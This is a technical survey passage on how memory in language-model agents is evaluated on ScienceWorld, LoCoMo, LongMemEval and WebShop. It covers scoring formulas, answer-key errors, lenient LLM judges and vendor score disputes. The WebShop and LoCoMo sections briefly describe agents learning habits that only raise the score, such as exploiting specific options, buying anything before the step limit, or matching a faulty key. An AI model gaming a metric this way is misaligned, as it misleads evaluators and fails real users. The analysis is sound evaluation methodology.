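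MCMA can produce summaries of what worked and reflections on what went wrong. On ScienceWorld the researchers used only the reflections, because summaries of successful attempts often had negative effects. They link this to the environment's greater variability. They tested the components separately only on ALFWorld, where the summaries helped, so the size of the harm on ScienceWorld is unknown.

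One possible cause is that the stove doesn't work in some variations of the change-of-state tasks, so the agent has to find another source of heat. A summary that recommends the stove would mislead the agent in those variations, while a warning to check that the substance is getting hotter would still be useful. Successful attempts aren't always harmful, though. ExpeL uses them too, and it raised the smaller model's score by four points.

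With advice from a version of the second model trained only on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 27.4 on ScienceWorld, not far below the 29.2 it reached with the version trained on science tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from a general skill at turning records into advice.

### Different tests under one name

*Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPT-4 Turbo agent completed 43% of ScienceWorld tasks without memory, 57% with ExpeL and 74% with the paper's own system. The 43% can't be compared directly with Qwen3-32B's 43.7 without memory, because Yang and colleagues counted completed tasks, whereas Liang and colleagues averaged partial credit.

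Yang and colleagues also used a different mix of tasks. They sampled 100 from the test set, and 40 of those asked the agent to find a living thing, a non-living thing, a plant or an animal, compared with 17% of tasks in the full benchmark. The sample contained no friction or genetics tasks. The researchers gathered experience on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the agent's experience could include substances that the original split would have kept out. Their system also prompts the agent to reconsider its plan when something goes wrong during an episode, so the rise from 43% to 74% isn't due to stored experience alone.

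Some versions of ScienceWorld change the task instructions. In one test file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the instruction for measuring gallium's melting point lists the useful objects (a thermometer, fridge, metal pot and stove) and tells the agent to pick up the thermometer and measure the temperature after melting the gallium. The instruction already contains much of what a memory could contribute.

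Step limits also vary. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps, Yang and colleagues up to 80, and Kumar and colleagues set a different limit for each group of tasks. Two papers' scores are comparable only if the task sample, instructions, simplifications, step limit and scoring rule all match.

The same commands may not always produce the same result in ScienceWorld. A user reported on the simulator's GitHub page that a fixed sequence of commands in a boiling task, which should have produced steam every time, failed to do so in six of eight runs, and in four of eight on a second try. The developers may have fixed this since. An evaluator can check by replaying a few recorded episodes on the installed version before comparing agents.

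## Long-term dialogue: LoCoMo and LongMemEval

In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the agent reads a long record of past conversations, keeps whatever its memory system stores, and then answers questions about the conversations. It has no rooms to search or commands to learn, and both benchmarks mainly test its memory for facts. A person or program has to grade the written answers, and many of the problems with the scores come from this grading.

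### Where LoCoMo's conversations come from

Maharana and colleagues used language models to write LoCoMo's conversations. Each conversation has two speakers, each with a persona (a short description of their life and character) and a timeline of events over several months. Some events lead to others, so a speaker might lose a job in one session and open a shop several sessions later. The speakers can also share images. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the images, because some sessions contradicted each other and some images didn't fit.

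The first version of LoCoMo had 50 conversations. Maharana explained on the project's GitHub page, in reply to praeclarumjj3's *Evaluation Benchmark Details* (2024), that the later release keeps only the longest. These ten conversations have about 600 turns each and up to 32 sessions. Their average length is 16,000 tokens according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), but 26,000 according to Chhikara, Khant and colleagues in *Mem0* (2025). Some papers still describe the first version. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), for instance, gives 50 conversations of about 300 turns.

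Each of the ten conversations comes with about 200 questions, so a memory system that stores one conversation badly can get many answers wrong.

### The question types, and the one that most studies drop

| Type | What the agent must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Recall something from one session | 841 |
| Multi-hop | Combine information from several sessions | 282 |
| Temporal | Work out when something happened, or in what order | 321 |
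| Open-domain | Combine what a speaker said with general knowledge | 96 |
| Adversarial | Recognise that the conversation doesn't contain the answer | 446 |
| All | | 1,986 |

Most memory studies leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which reduces the total from 1,986 to 1,540. Chhikara and colleagues did so because the dataset has no reference answers for them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* adds that most of the systems it compares don't support these questions, and that answering them depends more on spotting that a question is unanswerable than on memory.

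The missing answers can also cause errors in the scoring software. AutoMem's developers found that their evaluation program had given the memory product 100% on this type of question because it had no reference answer to check against. They now use a language model to mark these questions or leave them unscored. The questions can be marked without a reference answer, since the right response is always to say that the information isn't there. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, a test program for the benchmark, uses a rule to check for this response.

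Without these questions, a high score is weak evidence that an agent will admit ignorance. Suppose that Melanie has a dog, Caroline has no pets, and a user asks for the name of Caroline's dog. An agent that gives the name of Melanie's dog has made a serious mistake, but none of the 1,540 remaining questions has a false premise like this one. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested several memory systems on simulated chats and emails. The most accurate system declined to answer in only 8 of 972 responses, and 93.9% of its errors were specific and confident.

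If the adversarial questions count toward the total, an agent that answered "not mentioned" every time would get all 446 right and score 22% overall without remembering anything. These questions are better reported separately.

Scores for the other question types can also mislead. The open-domain type has only 96 questions, so a single answer changes its score by about one percentage point. Developers have also mixed up the labels. The published results of Memobase, another memory system, label the 841 single-hop questions "open_domain" and the 96 open-domain questions "multi_hop".

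A comparison table from Memori Labs, which also sells a memory system, seems to contain the same mix-up in only some rows. Weighting each question type's score by its number of questions should reproduce the overall score. This works for Memori's row only if the "temporal" column refers to the 321 temporal questions, but for Mem0, Zep and LangMem only if it refers to the 841 single-hop questions. The table therefore compares Memori's temporal score with its rivals' single-hop scores. The overall column is unaffected.

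### One answer scored two ways

LoCoMo originally scored answers by word-overlap F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference. Recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives an example where the question is what pets Melanie has and the reference answer is "Two cats and a dog". The system answered, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." Without "a" and "and", the reference has three words and the answer has ten. All three reference words appear in the answer, so *R* is 1 and *P* is 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46. An LLM judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference, should mark it correct.

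The table adds two made-up wrong answers to the same question.

| Answer | F1 | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey. | 0.46 | Right |
| Two cats and a rabbit. | 0.67 | Wrong |
| She often talks about her pets. | 0 | Wrong |

The answer with the rabbit gets a higher F1 score than the correct one because it is short and shares two of its three words with the reference. A developer can also raise F1 by shortening answers, without improving the memory. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports F1 gains on LoCoMo that disappeared once the scoring covered only the line with the answer. This finding counted against Chanhnourack's own memory product, Archivist.

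For these reasons, most recent studies use an LLM judge, whose scores can differ greatly from F1. On one set of Memobase answers, the average F1 was 0.51 and the judge's average was 0.76. A judge score of 0.75 may therefore be no improvement over an F1 of 0.5.

Judges also differ in strictness. *Synthius-Mem* notes that Mem0 instructs its judge to be generous. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page comparing the developer's memory system with Zep's, reports 77.9% with a lenient judge and 73.8% with a strict one. The page also reports that the right session was among the ten retrieved 95.75% of the time. Comparing that retrieval figure with another system's 75% for correct answers would be badly misleading.

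### What the 2026 audit found

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) checked the answer key for all 1,540 questions and found 99 errors (6.4%) that would affect scores. In 24 questions, the key attributes something to the wrong speaker. In another, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday. The key also identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search text used to find the photo, and memory systems never receive that text.

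If a system answered every question truthfully and the judge followed the key exactly, it would get 1,441 of 1,540 right, or 93.6%.

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the prompts from published evaluations. For each question, the lab generated a deliberately wrong answer that stayed on topic but left out every specific detail, much like "She often talks about her pets". The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers, but it caught about 89% of those with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

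Penfield Labs doesn't say in the post whether it sells a memory system, so it may have an interest in discrediting rivals' scores. But other researchers have found similar errors in the answer key. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 314 LoCoMo questions against the conversations and found 19 wrong reference answers, or 6.1%. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) includes a case in which the reference answer has the wrong weekday. Two human markers rejected the agent's correct answer, while the LLM judge checked the dialogue and accepted it. Spencer, who has released a memory library and so also has an interest, points out that anyone can rerun the audit and that an open complaint on LoCoMo's GitHub page supports it.

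The finding about the judge doesn't mean that 63% of the marks in published studies are wrong, because real systems usually give specific answers. For *EverMemOS* (2026), five people each marked answers to 25 LoCoMo questions, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 98.4% of the time. That sample is small and may have contained hardly any vague answers. *EvalMem* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement between people and a newer judge, GPT-5-mini.

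LLM judges agree with human markers less often when the marking scale is finer. In *A-TMA* (2026), a judge based on Llama 3.3 marked 50 LoCoMo answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed with a human marker on 72% of them. Most disagreements were over partial credit, especially for relative dates such as "last week" and for answers that named the right thing but left out a required detail.

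Together these results suggest that a judge can score one memory system accurately but accept far too many wrong answers from another. A system that finds the right conversation but not the detail will tend to answer vaguely, and the judge wrongly accepts vague answers. This would narrow the gap in scores between weak and strong systems. *MemLens* (2026) compared an LLM judge with fixed rules on a different benchmark that includes images, using questions that have one definite answer. The judge accepted a wrong answer in 5.4% of cases and rejected a right one in 1.0%. The order at the very top didn't change, but three systems with long-winded answers dropped out of the top ten when the rules were used instead.

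Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can write a few dozen vague answers and a few dozen with one wrong detail, then see how many the judge accepts. If it accepts many of the vague ones, its prompt should require the specific fact that answers the question.

### Scores above 93.6%

Some developers report LoCoMo scores above the audited ceiling. Zep, a company that sells a memory system, claims 94.7% on the 1,540 questions, or about 1,458 correct answers. That is at least 17 more than a system could get by answering truthfully if the judge followed the answer key. A list of published scores compiled by Zep's competitor Mem0 includes one of 96.1%, about 39 answers above the ceiling.

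Such a system must have received credit on some of the 99 faulty questions. The judge may have accepted a true answer that contradicted the key, in which case the credit was deserved. Or the system may have given the same wrong answer as the key, which could happen on the 24 questions with the wrong speaker. There, a system that ignores who said what would match the key, and one that tracks speakers would not. A developer who adjusted a system while looking at the failed questions could also have trained it, perhaps unintentionally, to reproduce the key's errors.

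Points above 93.6% therefore can't be taken as better memory, though they don't prove cheating. Small differences below that score are also hard to interpret. Systems scoring 91% and 93% differ by about 31 questions, less than a third of the 99 with a faulty answer key. Penfield Labs has published the full list of the 99, so evaluators can rescore saved answers without them.

### Giving the model the whole conversation

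When LoCoMo came out, its conversations were too long for many language models. Current models can read between 200,000 and a million tokens at once, according to Penfield Labs. An average LoCoMo conversation is 26,000 tokens by the higher estimate, about an eighth of the smallest of these context windows, so a full-context baseline is easy to run.

The full-context baseline often beats memory systems. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* points out that in Mem0's own 2025 results, this baseline scored about 73% and Mem0's best version about 68%. Memori Labs reports 87.52% for full context and 81.95% for its own product, the best of the four memory systems in its table. Both results are more credible because they are unfavourable to the companies that published them.

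Memory systems can still be worth using because they are cheaper and faster. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than the full-context baseline and that its slowest responses were 91% faster. Many developers would accept a five-point loss of accuracy for savings that large.

The comparison can also change as the history grows. Spencer tested five memory designs after three weeks of simulated history and again after nine. At three weeks, a model that read the full history did at least as well as the memory systems. The best pure memory design was a summary with a fixed size limit, which scored 94.2%. By nine weeks, the summary had discarded so much that its recall of early facts had fallen from 96% to 72%, and a design that stored facts in an unlimited graph had overtaken it. Spencer's own layered design, which combines a limited summary with an unlimited store,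 was then roughly level with the full-context model, and which scored higher depended on the judge. The layered design read about half as much text per question.

LoCoMo's histories are fixed in length and short by current standards, so a ranking based on them may not hold for an assistant that someone uses for years.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Mem0 and Zep, which sell competing memory systems, have used the same benchmark to reach opposite conclusions about whose is better.

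In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 compared their system with several others on LoCoMo and reported a score of 65.99% for Zep, slightly below Mem0's. Zep replied that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. It said Mem0 had given both speakers the user role, so the software treated them as one person whose identity kept changing, and had added dates to the message text instead of putting them in the field Zep uses to reason about time. Zep also complained that Mem0 ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which would affect speed but not accuracy.

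According to a summary by Atlan, a data software company, Zep then claimed 84%. Mem0 answered that the correct figure was 58.44% because Zep had wrongly included adversarial questions. Zep then published 75.14% and acknowledged an error in its earlier calculation.

The adversarial questions can't explain the whole gap between 84% and 58.44% if Zep included them in both the correct answers and the total. A score of 58.44% on 1,540 questions is 900 correct answers. If all 446 adversarial questions were added and answered correctly, the score would be 1,346 out of 1,986, or 68%. Either Zep counted correct adversarial answers without adding those questions to the total, or the two companies' tests also differed in other ways.

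The table shows the scores that different parties have published for the two products.

| Published by | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 paper | about 68% | 65.99% |
| Zep, first reply | | 84% |
| Mem0, recalculation | | 58.44% |
| Zep, corrected reply | | 75.14% |
| Memori Labs | 62.47% | 79.09% |
| Zep, sales page | 91.6% | 94.7% |

Mem0's score varies by 29 points and Zep's by 36. Some of this is real progress, since both companies have changed their products, but much of the rest may come from the setup. Penfield Labs notes that each memory system uses its own method for storing the conversations, its own answer prompt, and sometimes a different language model. Zep's margin of 0.17 points on its 75.14% score covers random variation between runs with one setup, but not the nine-point difference between Zep's configuration and Mem0's.

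Zep says that its latest comparison uses the same answer prompts and judge for both products, which removes two of these differences. But a company may still know how to configure its own product better than its competitor's. An independent evaluator can reduce this risk by asking each developer to check its product's configuration before the test. The evaluator should then run every system with the same answering model, prompt, judge and questions, and publish the answers so that others can regrade them.

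### What LongMemEval adds

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer than LoCoMo to how people use a personal assistant, because its conversations are between a user and an assistant helping with everyday tasks rather than between two people. It has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history.

The researchers began with 164 features of a person's life, such as commuting or pets. A language model wrote background stories and suggested questions. The researchers kept about 5% of the questions and rewrote most of those. They then split each answer into separate facts and had a model playing the user mention each fact in passing during a chat. For example, the user might reveal that they bought a new car by asking for help with car insurance. Annotators edited about 70% of these chats. The researchers placed the chats among unrelated ones, so a history can be as long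 as the evaluator wants.

Chanhnourack traces how memory systems handle the question "How many different doctors did I visit?" The history contains 45 sessions, three of which mention a family doctor, an ear, nose and throat specialist and a dermatologist. One doctor comes up twice, and the user is also considering a colonoscopy but hasn't had it. A simple system that retrieved the ten most similar sessions found none of those three and answered that the user had no recorded doctor's visits. A system with a wider search found all three, but the model still had to count the doctors correctly.

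LongMemEval also tests whether an agent keeps up with changes. In its knowledge-update questions, the user says one thing in an early session and something different later, such as a new address after moving house, and the agent has to give the newer information. The judge accepts an answer that also mentions the old information, as long as it is clear which is current. LoCoMo has no questions designed to test this, which both Wu and colleagues and Zep count among its main weaknesses.

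Another 30 questions rest on a false premise, such as a trip the user never mentioned, and the agent should say that it doesn't know. LongMemEval includes these in its standard score and gives the judge instructions for them, so researchers have less reason to drop them than with LoCoMo. But they make up only 6% of the total, so an agent could fail every one and still score 94%. This result also needs its own line in a report.

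False-premise questions are harder to mark than most. Wu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human experts and found at least 97% agreement on average, but 90% on false-premise questions answered by a small Llama model. When Chanhnourack had a second model re-mark 500 answers, the two judges disagreed on seven, and five of those answers were to false-premise questions.

### When the history fits in the prompt

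LongMemEval-S, the standard version of LongMemEval, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question. This is several times as much as LoCoMo but still fits in the context windows of current models. Penfield Labs therefore calls it a test of the context window rather than memory.

This criticism is partly right, but a model won't necessarily find everything in a history that fits in its prompt. GPT-4o could also hold the whole history in 2024, and Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped sharply when it had to read all of it. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, has about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions. In all three conditions below, GPT-4o took notes on what it read before answering.

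| What GPT-4o read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the sessions that contain the evidence | 92.4% |
| The full 115,000-token history | 64.0% |
| Ten passages retrieved from the 1.5-million-token history | 72.0% |

The model did better using retrieval on the much longer history than reading all of the shorter one. Penfield Labs' own example gives a similar result. When the software company Mastra tested GPT-4o on LongMemEval-S, the model scored 60.20% with the full history and 84.23% with Mastra's memory system. Good memory clearly improved that model's score on the benchmark.

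This advantage depends on the model's weakness with long prompts, and newer models handle them better. As the full-context score rises, a memory system has less to improve. Evaluators therefore need to run a full-context baseline with the same model they use for the memory system, rather than rely on the 2024 figures. Vendors don't always do this. Mem0, for example, reports 93.4% on LongMemEval and acknowledges that it hasn't published a matching full-context result. LongMemEval-M is the better choice where the budget allows, because its histories are too long for a context window of a million tokens.

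Simple retrieval has also become hard to beat on LongMemEval-S. In Chanhnourack's tests with a recent model, a basic search for ten similar sessions led to 454 correct answers out of 500, compared with 474 for the complete Archivist system. The gain is probably real, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but Chanhnourack developed the system on the same 500 questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

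The answering model can matter far more than this. Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved text to several models, and the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479. Some of the models also had different tools or extra instructions, so the spread doesn't only reflect ability, but it is still a strong reason to keep the model fixed when comparing memory systems.

The differences between the top scores are too small to mean much. Archivist's best setup answered 479 of 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another, while a competing system, Chronos, has a published score of 478. When the same judge marked all the first run's answers again, it changed three decisions and the total became 478.

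Published percentages may also not measure the same thing. Chanhnourack found that Mastra's headline score of 94.87% is the average of its scores on each question type, and that it answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. Another project's 481 correct answers came from a version of the data that contains only the sessions with the evidence, so the system didn't have to search for them. Corrected editions of the benchmark also exist, including a *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval* without the ambiguous questions. A useful report names the edition, the judge and the averaging method.

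### What the two benchmarks are good for

Neither benchmark needs a simulator. The agent only has to store the history, retrieve from it and write a sentence, so it can't lose points for a badly worded command or for reaching a step limit. If a developer changes how the system stores dates, a run on LoCoMo's 321 temporal questions can quickly indicate whether the change helped. On a household task, the same improvement could be hard to detect among failures unrelated to memory. But the simplicity is also a drawback. Spencer cites research in which agents with near-perfect LoCoMo scores failed badly once memory had to guide a series of decisions.

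Both benchmarks also mark which parts of the history contain each answer, so an evaluator can tell whether a system failed to store or find the evidence, or retrieved it but failed to use it. Giving the model only the relevant sessions, as in the first row of the GPT-4o table, shows how well it could do with perfect retrieval. Chanhnourack used these labels to examine the 23 questions that Archivist got right and the basic search got wrong. For 18 of them, the basic search had missed some of the evidence.

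Accuracy on each question type can show trade-offs that are not visible in the overall score. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original conversations with short extracted facts lowered overall accuracy because details were lost, but improved accuracy on questions that combine information from several sessions. They suggest the facts helped there because they present the same kind of information in a uniform way across sessions. A developer who checks accuracy by question type might therefore store both forms instead of rejecting the extracted facts because of the overall score.

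In a small 2024 test, Wu and colleagues had people hold short conversations with two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and then question the assistants in a new session. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversations went on, while Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned only indirectly. Both products may have changed in the two years since, but the same questions can still distinguish these two faults, which need different fixes.

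## Online shopping: WebShop

A WebShop task starts with a written request for a product and ends when the agent buys something or runs out of steps. A fixed formula scores the purchase, so the benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge. But the formula has quirks that an agent with memory can learn to exploit.

### The simulated shop

The shop's listings come from Amazon and cover fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. Yao and colleagues paid crowd workers to write 12,087 requests, which average about 16 words. Each worker saw a product with its features and options, and wrote a request that would lead a shopping assistant to it. The researchers set aside 500 requests for testing.

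The agent types a query on the search page and clicks buttons on every other page, for example to open a product, read its description, choose a size, go back or buy. A search returns at most 50 products, ten to a page, and the same query always gives the same results.

The search engine matches words, so the results depend on how the agent words its query. When the researchers searched for the full text of each request, the results left out the product it described more than half the time. The agent can still earn full marks by choosing any other product that meets the request.

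### How the formula scores a purchase

The reward *r* for a purchase runs from 0 to 1:

$$r = t \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

The request asks for *A* attributes and *O* options, and the purchase matches *a* and *o* of them. Attributes are hidden labels such as "waterproof", which the researchers drew from common phrases in the listings. Options are choices the agent clicks, such as a colour. The value of *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of available points that the purchase earns.

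The factor *t* lowers the reward if the agent buys the wrong type of product, since products of different types can share other features. Butter and plant-based meat, for instance, can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two. The factor depends on how well the product's title and categories match those of the target. The rule printed in the paper would give even the target product a factor of 0.5, which must be a mistake, so evaluators should check the code.

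One of the paper's requests is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The formula looks for two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so there are four points available. Suppose the agent finds a $75 pair with both attributes and clicks "Buy" without choosing a colour:

$$r = 1 \cdot \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{4} = 0.75$$

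The agent earns three quarters of the marks, but the purchase still counts as a failure, because success requires a reward of exactly 1.

Now suppose the agent does choose black and blue, but the listing calls the soles "cushioned" and so lacks the "soft sole" label. The reward is again 0.75, although the customer would probably be happy with the shoes.

Forgetting to choose an option was a common mistake among early agents. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to buy white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. It searched once, opened a product and bought it without choosing a size, and received a reward of 0.2. A person given the same request noticed that listings abbreviate "inches", searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades" and received the full reward.

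### Human and model results

WebShop has two measures. The score is the average reward multiplied by 100, and the success rate is the share of purchases with a reward of 1. The table shows the 2022 results on the 500 test requests.

| Shopper | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: search for the full request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Model trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
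| The same model after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average crowd worker | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| "Expert" crowd worker | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The experts were the crowd workers who did best in a trial. Their performance varied widely, and the best one succeeded on 69.5% of requests.

To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers wrote a program that could see the hidden labels and try every product and option in the results of one search. When it searched with the full request, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, so the results usually included a suitable product. The models' main difficulty was therefore choosing the right one.

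More recent studies give some no-memory results for general-purpose models. *EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini succeeded on 32.5% of 200 requests. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32% of 100 requests for GPT-4o with ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning before each command. *MemHarness* gives 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are all well behind the current best, so the figures don't show what a leading model can do. The two GPT-4o results also differ by eight points, which is another reason to run a new baseline for each study.

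### What an agent can usefully remember

WebShop doesn't test fact memory, because each request contains everything the agent needs to know and no past order or preference affects the right answer. Facts remembered from earlier requests, such as a previous customer's shoe size, can only mislead the agent.

Within-episode memory does matter. In one human demonstration, the shopper looked at a pillow cover, explored several others and returned to the first, taking 17 actions in all. Many current setups make this kind of backtracking difficult. The *MemHarness* agent sees only its three most recent observations and has to finish within 15 steps. Expert shoppers visited 11.3 pages on average, but one visited 114 on a single request. As with ALFWorld, a memory system may score higher just because it restores earlier parts of the current episode.

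An agent with experience memory might carry search habits from one task to the next, such as leaving out words that listings abbreviate or trying a shorter query when the first one fails. It can also learn that an option counts toward the score only if the agent clicks it.

Yao and colleagues gave their crowd workers a guide with much of this advice. In it, they told workers not to paste in the whole request, to select the options even if the product's title already mentioned them, and to ignore the pictures when judging a match. As with the ALFWorld procedures, giving this guide to the no-memory agent would be a useful comparison.

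An agent can learn some habits that only raise its score. Yao and colleagues note that a few options are so specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", that an agent could use them to find the product and ignore the rest of the request. An agent might also learn to buy anything before it reaches the step limit, because even a poor purchase usually scores more than the zero it would get for buying nothing, though most real customers would prefer no purchase to the wrong one.

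Recent systems store fairly general memories. For example, one memory from *MemHarness* is to check the visible titles and attributes against the request before clicking on a product. In the published example, the model turned this advice into a recommendation for a particular pair of women's shoes, but every detail came from the request and the current page.

Wen and colleagues also store rules about the interface. For WebShop, their system kept two rules, which were to search only on pages that allow it and to click only on buttons that are there. Such rules can prevent many wasted steps, because WebShop rejected 50 of the 240 commands in the training records. As with ALFWorld, an agent that receives a list of valid commands doesn't need to remember either rule.

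### Where the scores mislead

Agents can rank differently by score and by success rate. The first two rows below come from *MemHarness* and the third from the 2022 results. The last column shows the average score on failed tasks, calculated from the score and success rate.

| Agent | Score | Success rate | Average score on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 35.9% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct | 46.2 | 19.5% | 33 |
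| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |

Gemini has the highest success rate and the lowest score. Its failed episodes scored so low that many probably ended without a purchase. The fixed rule always buys the first result, which tends to match part of the request. Reporting the share of episodes that end without a purchase would show this difference.

A change can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 2.5 points but slightly lowered its success rate. The model had learned to buy sooner, after looking at fewer products. It matched more attributes and prices but chose the right options less often.

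Scoring against the hidden labels underrates good shoppers. Yao and colleagues rescored 100 expert purchases by hand, giving credit for synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight", and their average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The same correction added only 1.4 points for average workers. A memory system that learns which phrases earn credit could raise its score without making better purchases.

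*MemHarness* reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on WebShop succeeded 66.1% of the time without any memory, compared with 59.6% for human experts. But the training rewarded the model for satisfying WebShop's scoring formula, so the comparison doesn't show that the model understands customers better than people do.

Many studies use different subsets of the 500 test requests. Liu and colleagues tested on 200 and Wen and colleagues on 100, while *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) describes another version with the first 251, divided into easy and hard requests. At a success rate of 35%, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points with 100 requests, 3.4 with 200 and 2.1 with 500, so a gain of three points on 100 requests could easily be due to chance.

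WebShop measures a skill that carries over to real sites. When Yao and colleagues tested their two trained models on Amazon with 100 requests and scored the results by hand, the success rates were 27% and 25%, close to those in the simulator. But nobody receives the goods, so the benchmark can't measure whether a customer is satisfied. Stock and prices never change. No customer comes back either, so testing memory for a customer's preferences would require linked purchases across sessions.

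### What changed after Reflexion

*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a simple form of memory for agents that retry a task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The researchers tested this on 100 WebShop requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. They concluded that the method couldn't solve tasks that require much variety and exploration. The method worked better on questions about Wikipedia, where search queries don't have to be as precise.

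*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) later reported a similar result after giving agents 30 attempts at each of 50 requests. The agent with reflections did about as well as one that simply tried again. A method that explored several branches of possible actions did noticeably better, so extra attempts could help if the agent used them to explore.

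Several recent papers on memory systems report gains on WebShop. One of them, *MEMWM* (2026), uses a second model to predict which page each possible command would lead to, so the agent can compare the commands before choosing one. To help with these predictions, its memory stores search results and product pages from earlier episodes.

| Study | Backbone model | Measure | Baseline | With the study's system |
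|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Success rate | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Success rate | 32% | 51% |
| *MemHarness* | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on WebShop | Success rate | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| *MEMWM* | Qwen2.5-7B | Score | 41.6 | 46.9 |
| *MEMWM* | Qwen3-8B | Score | 50.0 | 51.9 |

Better backbone models don't seem to be the main explanation. Liu and colleagues added six memory systems to GPT-5-mini without further training the model. Success rates on WebShop ranged from 28.0% to 35.0%, compared with 32.5% without memory. Their own system scored highest, but it made only five more successful purchases out of 200 than the agent without memory. On ALFWorld, the same system raised the success rate from 52.9% to 88.6%. Adding past experience to the prompt without further training still did little for shopping, at least with this small model.

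Most of the gain in *MemHarness* comes from training. Its model learns by reinforcement learning to judge each retrieved memory and either adapt it to the current page or reject it. On WebShop it rejects 56% of them. With memory switched off at test time, the trained model still succeeded on 73.6% of requests, so only two of the 9.5 points it gained over ordinary reinforcement learning depended on having memories available then. The other 7.5 may come from training with memories, but the model also had a warm-up on 400 examples prepared with GPT-5.1, which could account for some of the difference if the baseline didn't have it.

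Without such training, memory can make an agent much less successful. In the same study, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 7.8% of requests alone and 2.0% with Mem0.

Wen and colleagues achieved the largest gain without training the backbone model. Their system retrieves memories, but it also plans the purchase in stages, monitors progress and checks each command against its interface rules, giving the agent up to five chances to correct an invalid one. They tested these components separately only on ALFWorld. On WebShop, ExpeL, which also drew on experience from 50 training tasks, succeeded on 29% of requests, three percentage points below the agent without memory. This suggests that Wen and colleagues' gain depends heavily on how their system organises and checks the agent's work.

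The gains in *MEMWM* are harder to interpret. The paper calls its results success rates in one place and task scores in another. They are almost certainly scores, because a success rate over 200 requests would normally be a multiple of 0.5 and the exact baseline figure is 41.57. They therefore can't be compared with the success rates in the other rows. The comparison with the baseline also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the baseline's prediction model learned only from examples, while the one with memory had reinforcement learning as well. Saved pages are unusually reliable in WebShop because the shop never changes. In a real shop, the agent might rely on an old price or try to buy something that has sold out.

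The test has also changed. Reflexion's agent retried a request it had already failed, while most recent systems use experience from other requests to handle a new one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) returns to retrying failed requests and combines this with reinforcement learning. Its agent reads the record of a failed attempt, writes a better plan and starts again. To test whether reflection helps, the agent should be compared with one that has the same training and number of attempts but no reflections. The second agent should also be told that its previous attempt failed, since knowing this could be enough to make it try a different product.

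## Combining the families into one fair test

A memory system that does well on one of the four families may do badly on another, so it is worth testing on all of them. It is hard to keep the comparison fair across tasks that differ in almost every respect, and to decide how much each extra family adds.

### What each family adds

Researchers test most memory systems narrowly. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 systems and found that half had results on only one benchmark and no measure of cost or speed. LoCoMo and LongMemEval accounted for 62% of all system-benchmark pairings.

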